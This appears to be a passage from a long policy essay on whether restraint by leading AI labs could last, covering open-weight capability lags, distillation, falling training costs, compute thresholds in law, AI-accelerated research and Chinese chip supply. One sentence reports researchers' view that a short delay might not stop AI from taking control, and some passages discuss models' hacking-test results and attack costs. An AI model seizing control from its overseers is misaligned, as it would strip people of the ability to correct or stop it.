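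Anthropic wants every sufficiently capable model to pass safety tests before release, whether its weights are open or closed. It has an interest in this because it competes with open-weight developers. Still, testing before release makes the most sense for open models, because their developers can't recall the weights once they are out. CEPA reports that others in the industry regard openness itself as the safeguard. The White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, but by September, according to Mozilla, Washington had decided against one.

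### Three months behind, or seven

The capability lag is the time between one group of developers reaching a capability and another group matching it. Raschka's lags of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, come from an index of general capability. They also depend on the day of measurement, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and 52 when it began offering the model through its own apps on October 23.

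The lag in cybersecurity looks longer, at six to seven months. Epoch AI combines the results of several hacking tests into a single score. On October 16, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, and the estimate came a week too early to include Kimi K3.1 Pro.

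AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, using two kinds of test. In one, models attempted 70 short hacking tasks, with five tries at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In the other, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as a closed model from the previous November. AISI trusts this result less because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot keep up a long series of steps.

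The two cybersecurity estimates are closer than they look because AISI measures the lag between release dates, while Epoch AI measured it up to the day of its analysis. GLM-5.3 had been out for about two months by then, so it was four or five months behind when it was released.

Mozilla took another approach, using METR's data on how long a task a model can complete. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and records the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla found that open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. For closed models, the length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks longer by a factor of

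2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

An open model that can manage a seven-hour task would thus be competing with closed models that can manage about twelve hours.

| Estimate | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best American open-weight model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
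| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |

It is unclear whether open models have been catching up since 2024. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag at nearly ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and at two to three and a half months by mid-2026. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. R1 was one of the first models to copy OpenAI's method of training a model to reason at length before answering, so it may have closed a large gap that remained after V3's release a month earlier.

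Raschka's figures show no steady trend either. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95. Epoch AI's figure for the average lag rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The lag in cybersecurity does seem to have shrunk from the six to ten months that AISI measured for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

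The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If the leaders improve twice as fast as before, a model three months behind them is twice as far behind in ability. *On Kimi K3* describes the model as fewer months behind than its predecessors, but adds that "the months are denser now".

### Doubts about the benchmarks

These estimates probably make open models look better than they are in ordinary use. Developers can train toward a well-known test, deliberately or because its questions have leaked into their training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine benchmarks with public questions to eight with private ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones.

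Tasks outside the standard tests give a similar impression. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met Epoch's standards, but the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks that suited the closed models. Kimi K3 had the same weakness. Its general scores put it about three months behind, though *On Kimi K3* guessed six, partly because Moonshot had run every test at maximum effort. But Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart tested its ability to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder.

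The leading labs' unreleased models could make the real gap even wider. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. One attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, against $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at advertised prices. V4-Pro is clearly worse at hacking, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

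The general lag between frontier and open-weight models is probably somewhat longer than three months, but it would have to be several times longer to make much difference to a pause that lasted for years.

### Learning from the leaders' answers

Some of the open-weight developers' speed comes from the leaders themselves. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. It sends the stronger model a great many problems, collects the answers, throws out the bad ones, and trains its own model to predict the rest token by token. (Strictly speaking, distillation means copying the probabilities that the stronger model gives to every possible token. Outside customers seldom see these, and people now use the word for both methods.)

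Distillation needs little data. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 can be distilled with around 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the data used in a large model's main stage of training. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

R1's own offspring show what the method can transfer. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with these results:

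| Model | Parameters in use per token | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest of these Qwen models kept most of R1's ability, but the smallest lost more than half of it. Distillation therefore reduces the computing power a developer needs but doesn't eliminate the need for it. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer come close to the frontier with several times less computing power, a saving not quite large enough to make up for having a tenth as much as the leaders.

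Followers also copy ideas. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months. R1 may have used a tenth of o1's computing power, though the o1 figure is speculative. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Even a developer that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, which is about as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's entire lag in December 2026.

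How much the followers depend on this help is disputed. In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot of covertly distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). Anthropic thinks Chinese labs have stayed close only through talent, gaps in export controls and large-scale distillation. It wants the government to act against the last two, but a pause in America would not take away the labs' talent.

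The development of K3.1 Pro suggests that Moonshot is fairly independent of the leading developers. A follower can copy answers only where the leader's model will give them, and closed models often refuse to write attacks on software. That might explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at writing them. K3.1 Pro, released three months after Kimi K3, solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3 percent. Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's general improvement to reinforcement learning. Distillation can give a model a good starting point for reinforcement learning, but the developer must still build the practice tasks and pay for the computing.

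### What followers would do during a pause

Axios reports that American labs and officials fear that if they slowed down alone, they would lose the lead to China, where open-weight models are closing the gap. But *America First* argues that labs whose progress depends on American models could not take the lead if those models stopped improving. Each view may be right about a different stage of a pause.

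If the leaders paused, they would presumably keep selling access to their existing models. Followers could keep learning from those models, so even a very dependent follower might catch up at its usual pace. It would then have nobody to copy and could advance only through its own research, so dependence on the leaders would do more to prevent followers from overtaking them than from catching up.

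A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let *L* be the lag when the pause begins, *T* the length of the pause, and *d* the share of a follower's progress that requires newer models from the leaders. If the pause lasts longer than the lag, the follower ends it ahead by

lead = (1 − *d*) × (*T* − *L*)

measured in months of progress at the usual pace. For a lag of three months:

| Length of pause | No dependence (*d* = 0) | Half (*d* = 0.5) | Nearly complete (*d* = 0.9) |
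|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4 months ahead | 2 months | Less than 1 month |
| 12 months | 9 months ahead | 4.5 months | About 1 month |
| 36 months | 33 months ahead | 16.5 months | About 3 months |

Nobody has measured *d*, and the calculation assumes that followers have enough chips to keep going at the frontier, which Epoch AI doubts. The leaders could also reduce the result by withholding better models or making their current ones harder to copy. Even so, the leaders would lose rather little in a pause as short as the biologists' if followers depend on them for half their progress. A pause of several years would be safe for the leaders only if followers depended on them almost completely, which the evidence from Moonshot makes unlikely.

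If only the leading developers paused, the public would also lose time to prepare. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as a period when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws in computer systems, before attackers get equally good models without safeguards. Once an open-weight model matched the paused frontier, attackers and defenders would have equally good tools.

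For Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws, this head start gave defenders at least six months. Anthropic declined to release the model in April 2026, and in October the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index still scored five points below it. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open-weight models had overtaken the debate about such restrictions.

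A lasting pause would therefore need the consent of the few open-weight developers near the frontier, such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon, but not of the many people who download their models.

### Moonshot weakens its own model

Open-weight developers can withhold dangerous capabilities, as Moonshot tried to do with K3.1 Pro. Before releasing the model, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general programming. It said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This resembles the biological containment that Sydney Brenner promoted at Asilomar, in which researchers weakened their bacteria in case any escaped, although Moonshot released its model deliberately.

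The cuts weakened the model only modestly. A version trained with the material left in solved 90.5 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 81 percent for the released model. Removing the material took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The rest apparently came with better general programming skill, which Moonshot could hardly remove without ruining the product. Someone who downloads the model could probably also restore some of the lost skill with further training.

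DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7 percent on the same test, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Anyone who found K3.1 Pro too weak at hacking could therefore download DeepSeek's stronger model instead. But Moonshot did give up a chance to lead, because K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model by about five points without the cuts.

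Moonshot's stated aim would have its greatest effect during a pause. Every few months, the company can now release an open model that is better at hacking without passing the closed labs, because those labs keep improving too. If they stopped, Moonshot would have to stop improving its open models' hacking skills once those models caught up, or abandon the aim. But it has stated no such aim for other capabilities, or for models it doesn't release.

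## Do better algorithms and cheaper training let more developers in?

A developer that cannot afford to train a frontier model today may be able to afford an equally capable one in a few years. Cheaper chips alone would cut the cost of a $140 million training run to about $35 million in five years, and better algorithms may bring a larger saving in a single year. But by then the leaders will have used the same improvements to build better models.

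### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from the rise in capability that growth in training compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth in output that extra inputs do not explain.

The method needs a measure of capability that works across many years, and most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models master them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*, related by

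expected score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Because the models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a computer could find the values that best fitted all 1,324 scores at once. The estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, and the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year.

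The next step relates capability to training compute:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

The number *k* describes how much a developer gains from extra compute with unchanged methods, and *b* describes the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues looked for families of models that a developer had trained by the same recipe at different sizes. Only three had enough data, all of them generations of Meta's Llama, and the average was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

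e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate is very uncertain, mainly because of *k*. The first two Llama generations imply that requirements fall four- or fivefold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, they estimated a ninefold fall a year.

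### From a data center to a few server racks

Suppose a capability needs 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls sixfold a year. The table assumes a 90-day training run and a constant rental price of about $2.60 per chip-hour, roughly the price after the rise in early 2026.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for 90 days | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | $180 million |
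| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,300 | $30 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | $5 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | $0.8 million |

A developer with a twentieth of the original compute would reach the capability after

ln 20 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.67 years

or about 20 months. It would take 26 months if requirements fell fourfold a year, and 12 if they fell twentyfold.

The number of possible entrants grows accordingly. At the end of 2025, owners other than the five largest American companies had enough chips for about 180 of the original runs at once. By the end of 2026, the same chips could handle about 1,100 runs, and they would belong to far more organizations than could meet in one conference hall.

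These costs apply to a developer that already knows the improved methods, and the leaders keep many of them secret. Anthropic has not disclosed which new algorithms went into its 2026 models or how much each one helped, according to a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). A newcomer will therefore probably wait longer than the table suggests, unless the methods leak quickly.

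### Why the frontier can stay with a few

A developer that waits 20 months will find that the frontier has moved. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes between an access effect of cheaper training, in which more developers can afford any given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which every developer gets more from its compute. The largest investors can use the performance effect to reach new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

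Ho and colleagues' equation makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. If two developers use equally good methods, *b* is the same for both and drops out of the comparison:

gap in capability = *k* × ln(ratio of their compute)

A twentyfold difference in compute gives a gap of 0.168 × 3.0 ≈ 0.50, or about 11 months of progress at the frontier's pace of 0.55 a year. Better methods raise both developers by the same amount, so the smaller developer will stay 11 months behind as long as its compute grows at the same rate as the leader's. If its compute does not grow at all, it will need 20 months to match today's frontier. By then the frontier will have advanced by about 0.9, nearly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

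Companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute should be about eight months behind. Open-weight models lag by roughly that much on private benchmarks, but by less on public ones.

Which effect matters more depends on the danger. A model that can help a novice make a known pathogen remains dangerous after better models appear, so the access effect matters more in that case. In cybersecurity, the relative strength of attackers' and defenders' models also matters, and the performance effect can favor defenders who have the newest models.

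### Savings that need a large scale

All these calculations assume that a better method saves small and large developers the same proportion of compute. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say they lacked the data to test it. The earlier *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) tested one way the savings could depend on scale and judged the effect negligible.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found reasons to think otherwise. They started with the earlier analysis's estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to trace the gain to particular inventions. They took a small modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

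The components Gundlach and colleagues tested cut training compute by less than tenfold in total. Combining inventions also helped less than their separate savings implied. Multiplying those savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, an older type of network, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold. From other research, they estimated that the methods they had not tested added less than another tenfold. At small scales, they could therefore explain less than a hundredfold of the 22,000-fold improvement.

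The missing gains seem to appear only with more compute. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Another gain that depends on scale came from changing how developers divide their compute. They had followed an earlier rule that used too much of it to add parameters and too little to add training text, which wasted more compute as models grew.

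Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the largest models of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold improvement. The two scale-dependent changes made up 88 percent of it, measured on a logarithmic scale. The researchers conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with a lot of compute more than smaller ones.

The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as Kimi K3, so applying the results to frontier models requires a long extrapolation. The two big changes are old and well known, so a developer entering the field today can use them without having to discover them. The experiments do not show whether the improvements of 2025 and 2026, many of them in reinforcement learning, depend on scale in the same way.

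*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers an extreme version of scale dependence. Let *A* be the quality of the available algorithms and *T* a developer's training compute. The usual assumption is

capability = *A* × *T*

and the extreme alternative is

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose that *A* is 10, a large developer has a *T* of 10 and a small one has a *T* of 2. Under the usual assumption their capabilities are 100 and 20. Under the alternative they are 100 and 4, because the small developer cannot make full use of the algorithms. A further improvement in algorithms would help neither of them until it got more compute.

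The same work suggests another explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers may have developed methods that suit large scales because they expected more compute every year. If so, a small developer, or a lab under a compute limit, might find methods that suit smaller scales once it had a reason to look.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the distortion is small when one measures progress over short periods. In Davidson's invented example, a lab uses 10^25 operations for its best model in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The newer model would have needed 10^26 operations with the 2025 methods, so efficiency appears to have risen a little over threefold. At the 2025 scale, the 2026 methods might raise efficiency only 2.5-fold. The difference is modest because compute grew only threefold. A newcomer with a twentieth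 of the leader's compute is further from the scale for which the leader chose its methods, so it would probably lose more of the benefit.

### Frontier models below the legal threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

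Kaplan attributes this to algorithms, which he says have dominated the growth of capabilities in the past few years. In Ho and colleagues' figures, which cover earlier models, algorithms account for a little over half of the growth. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, however fast its research went. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. These details come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article.

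"Most" allows for important exceptions. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations, and that the first Fable 5 took perhaps 3 × 10^26. He also thinks methods that became available in 2026 cut the operations needed about threefold. If so, a developer that knew these methods could now match that model with about 10^26.

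Better algorithms create a problem for laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53, which passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. A model near the frontier could now fall below that threshold and escape rules that legislators wrote for such models. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25.

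If requirements fall sixfold a year, a tenfold cut will buy

ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years

or about 15 months. To keep covering the same capability, legislators would have to reach 4.6 × 10^23 operations within three years. A line that low would catch any organization with a million dollars to spend, including many universities, unless the law exempted small developers. It would also catch plenty of harmless models whose developers had used their compute badly.

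Regulators might still use a compute threshold as a first filter, then test models' capabilities to decide which ones face strict rules. 自由時報 reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, wants governments to pay more attention to what models can do and how much AI takes part in its own development.

International agreements that rely on monitoring chips have a similar problem. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposal from the research group AI Futures Project. As backslashN describes it, developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller, unwatched clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter infers that secret projects would be easier than the planners thought, so a pause could not last as long. In the worked example, inspectors looking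 for a forbidden training run would have to find 32,000 chips today but only about 150 in three years, which would fit in a few server racks.

### When AI does the research

Even if training gets cheaper, fewer developers could remain at the frontier if the leaders' own AI makes their research much faster. METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence that this has begun. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

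Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

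Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR also says that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic has very probably sped up, but the size of the speedup is less certain.

OpenAI's figures are just as hard to interpret. METR estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but progress on measures of their capability has not accelerated nearly as much. Researchers have not agreed on what the difference means, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee's view that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently rather than having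 more of it. If so, AI is speeding up the efficiency gains that bring newcomers closer to today's frontier, provided they learn the methods.

The leaders have an advantage in this kind of research because they have the chips to test what their AI proposes, can keep the results secret, and use better models than they sell. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. Anthropic's public models had gained 9.5 points since June, so at that pace the internal model was about three and a half months ahead. A developer three months behind the best public models could therefore be more than six months behind the best internal ones.

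If the leaders alone sped up, the gap would widen quickly. Suppose a follower is three months behind a leader moving at the same pace, and the leader then doubles its pace. After a year, the follower would be where the leader was seven and a half months earlier.

AI does not seem to have concentrated the field among fewer developers yet. The best open-weight models have stayed roughly three to four months behind the leaders' public models since October 2025. If the leaders are speeding up, followers must be speeding up too to keep that lag constant. Followers can rent the leaders' public models or run open-weight ones to help with their own research, and distillation passes on some of the leaders' gains. But the lag is not measured against the leaders' private models, so AI could already be concentrating the field without this appearing in public rankings.

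Much bigger changes are possible if AI research starts to feed on itself. In many economic models, this depends on a ratio:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

When *r* is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency. More efficient AI can then do more research, so progress keeps accelerating even if nobody adds chips. When *r* is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the acceleration fades. Davidson thinks that algorithms that only work well at large scale reduce *r* only slightly, but asks the labs to publish data that would settle the question. If *r* exceeds 1, a lab a few months ahead could extend its lead greatly before others obtained its methods. The number of labs at the frontier might then fall to one or two, each with a very strong reason not to stop.

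### Keeping a capability rare, or slowing the frontier

The labs could agree not to release a model that is good at designing weapons, but the compute needed to build another would keep falling. At a sixfold annual decline, the requirement would fall to about a third in seven months, the length of the 1974 moratorium, and to less than a hundredth in three years. An outsider with the latest methods could then match the model using that fraction of the original compute. Withholding a model therefore will not keep the capability rare for long, though it can allow time to fix software or prepare other defenses.

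The labs could also gain time by slowing the spread of better methods. If the compute requirement fell threefold a year instead of sixfold, a developer with a twentieth of the compute would wait 33 months instead of 20. A pause in the leaders' research might have some of this effect, since they probably discover many of the methods that others adopt. A pause that covered only large training runs would have much less effect, because researchers could keep improving algorithms in smaller experiments.

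Slowing the frontier is more feasible for a small group, because only the developers close enough to advance it need to cooperate. But if Kaplan is right, limiting the size of training runs would hardly slow them, so an agreement would have to limit the research itself.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities. Each company would disclose how it used its chips, and an independent auditor would check. In the paper's example, a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research would cut that share to 19 percent. Most of the freed compute would go to serving customers, and some to safety research and safeguards. A company could not escape such a limit by making its training runs smaller. But it could still argue about what counts as capabilities research, and better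 algorithms would let it get more from the compute it was allowed.

The labs have taken a few steps in this direction. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among the three things the company wants the public to be able to track. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put more effort into security and alignment. He has also suggested a cooling-off period, 凤凰网 reports, in which a lab would spend some days testing a newly trained internal model before using it for capabilities research. The cooling-off period would address AI-driven research more directly than the postponement does, since Anthropic can keep improving its existing models during the postponement.

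Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think that delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking control, and they would use it to put a more durable agreement in place.

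## Can restraint among American labs survive competition from China?

If every American lab agreed to pause, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers could carry on. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 also had a foreign rival, though hardly any of them knew that the Soviet Union was setting up a secret program to make weapons with the same technique.

### The Soviet weapons program

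President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, but Soviet leaders soon expanded theirs. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the massive expansion at the end of 1971. He thinks a small group of senior scientists at the Soviet Academy of Sciences did much to keep the program going. Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, explains that Soviet leaders built the program around new biotechnologies and wanted to use recombinant DNA to create new strains of bacteria and viruses.

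The program's later work came close to both types of experiment in the Berg letter. Soviet scientists engineered antibiotic resistance into dangerous bacteria. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they also spent years trying to make a viral "chimera", which combines genetic material from two or more organisms.

| Date | Open science | Soviet weapons program |
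|---|---|---|
| Late 1971 | Berg's laboratory joins DNA from two sources | The Central Committee approves the expansion |
| April 1972 | – | The Soviet Union signs the Biological Weapons Convention |
| April 1974 | Berg's committee decides to ask for a pause (April 17) | The government creates Biopreparat, a civilian cover organization (April 24) |
| February 1975 | Five Soviet scientists join the consensus at Asilomar | – |
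| March 1975 | – | The convention comes into force, and the program now violates it |
| 1989 and 1992 | – | Senior scientists defect and reveal the program's full size |

The Soviet bioweapons program included five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and production facilities that worked under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Academy of Sciences provided some of that cover, so one or more of the five Soviet delegates at Asilomar may have known about the weapons work. The program probably did not break the moratorium, though, because Biopreparat, its civilian arm, was only ten months old when the pause ended and spent its early years building institutes and learning the recombinant DNA technique.

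Americans' ignorance of this probably helped the pause hold, since nobody could argue that waiting would let the Soviet Union get ahead. But knowing might not have changed much. The United States had already given up biological weapons, the deferred experiments were basic research, and the delay was only seven months. The moratorium was also meant to prevent accidents, and a Soviet lead would not have made an accident at Stanford less likely.

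A longer pause than Asilomar's would have been harder to defend. Scientists who fear a rival tend to keep their work secret rather than delay it. In 1939, Leo Szilard and his colleagues felt threatened by Nazi Germany, and they asked physicists to stop publishing while urging them to work faster.

Soviet leaders may have felt threatened by an American biological weapons program that did not exist. American intelligence reportedly fed Moscow false information that the United States had secretly kept its weapons. The Soviet leadership intensified its own work in January 1973, at about the time this information arrived. The Biological Weapons Convention gave neither country a way to check whether the other was complying. Leitenberg notes that a British draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research, but that the American and Soviet version dropped both.

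### Chinese developers and their chips

American AI labs know who their foreign competitors are and can download many of their models. Six American developers and two Chinese ones, Moonshot and Z.ai, may have been within six months of the frontier in December 2026. On public tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the frontier. DeepSeek and MiniMax are also strong Chinese developers, and the technology giants Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have far more money than any of these four.

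Computing power is China's main weakness. Its developers have four ways to get chips:

| Source | Quantity | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese manufacturers | Huawei's 2026 output is under 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power | Memory and outdated equipment |
| Licensed imports | 879,000 chips approved by May 2026 | No confirmed deliveries |
| Smuggling | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | American enforcement |
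| Renting in other countries | Unknown | A new American rule in November 2026 |

Huawei's most immediate problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's estimate of 4 percent includes foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects memory supplies to improve by 2030, but Huawei's chips would still be three to four years behind Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4 percent for 2026 and projects 2 percent for 2027, even on generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can make.

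Huawei depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced equipment. SMIC gets fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does. It also takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Huawei processor, compared with about three at TSMC for similar technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

Even a small share of Nvidia's output is a lot of computing power. If chip sales kept growing at their recent rate, Nvidia sold very roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and 4 percent of that is 800,000. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 of them. China therefore has enough chips to train a frontier model, but far fewer than the American labs have for the experiments that come before training.

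American policy on chip sales to China has swung back and forth. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing licenses by default for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began judging each application separately. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that the records mark the approved ones as "not shipped". Nvidia says it has stopped sending H200s to China. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 75,000 that Alibaba was allowed to buy would be enough for two frontier training runs at once.

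By November, support for chip curbs had grown in Washington. Members of Congress pressed for at least four bills on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). One would make companies track where their chips are, and another would help the government stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips abroad.

The Commerce Department acted against renting without waiting for Congress. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a November 16 rule that requires exporters and data centers to check who owns or controls their customers. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Chip policy reversed within a year, so a pause that relied on export controls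 for several years would be risky.

### China's official position

Chinese leaders have said for years that people must stay in control of AI. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asks developers to ensure that they do. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping repeated this message in Washington in September 2026. According to the Chinese account of the talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

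The 2023 initiative also supports a role for the United Nations and objects to countries using technological monopolies to disrupt the supply chain, a clear reference to American chip controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public must register their systems and, in many cases, pass a security assessment. Those rules deal largely with content, including political content.

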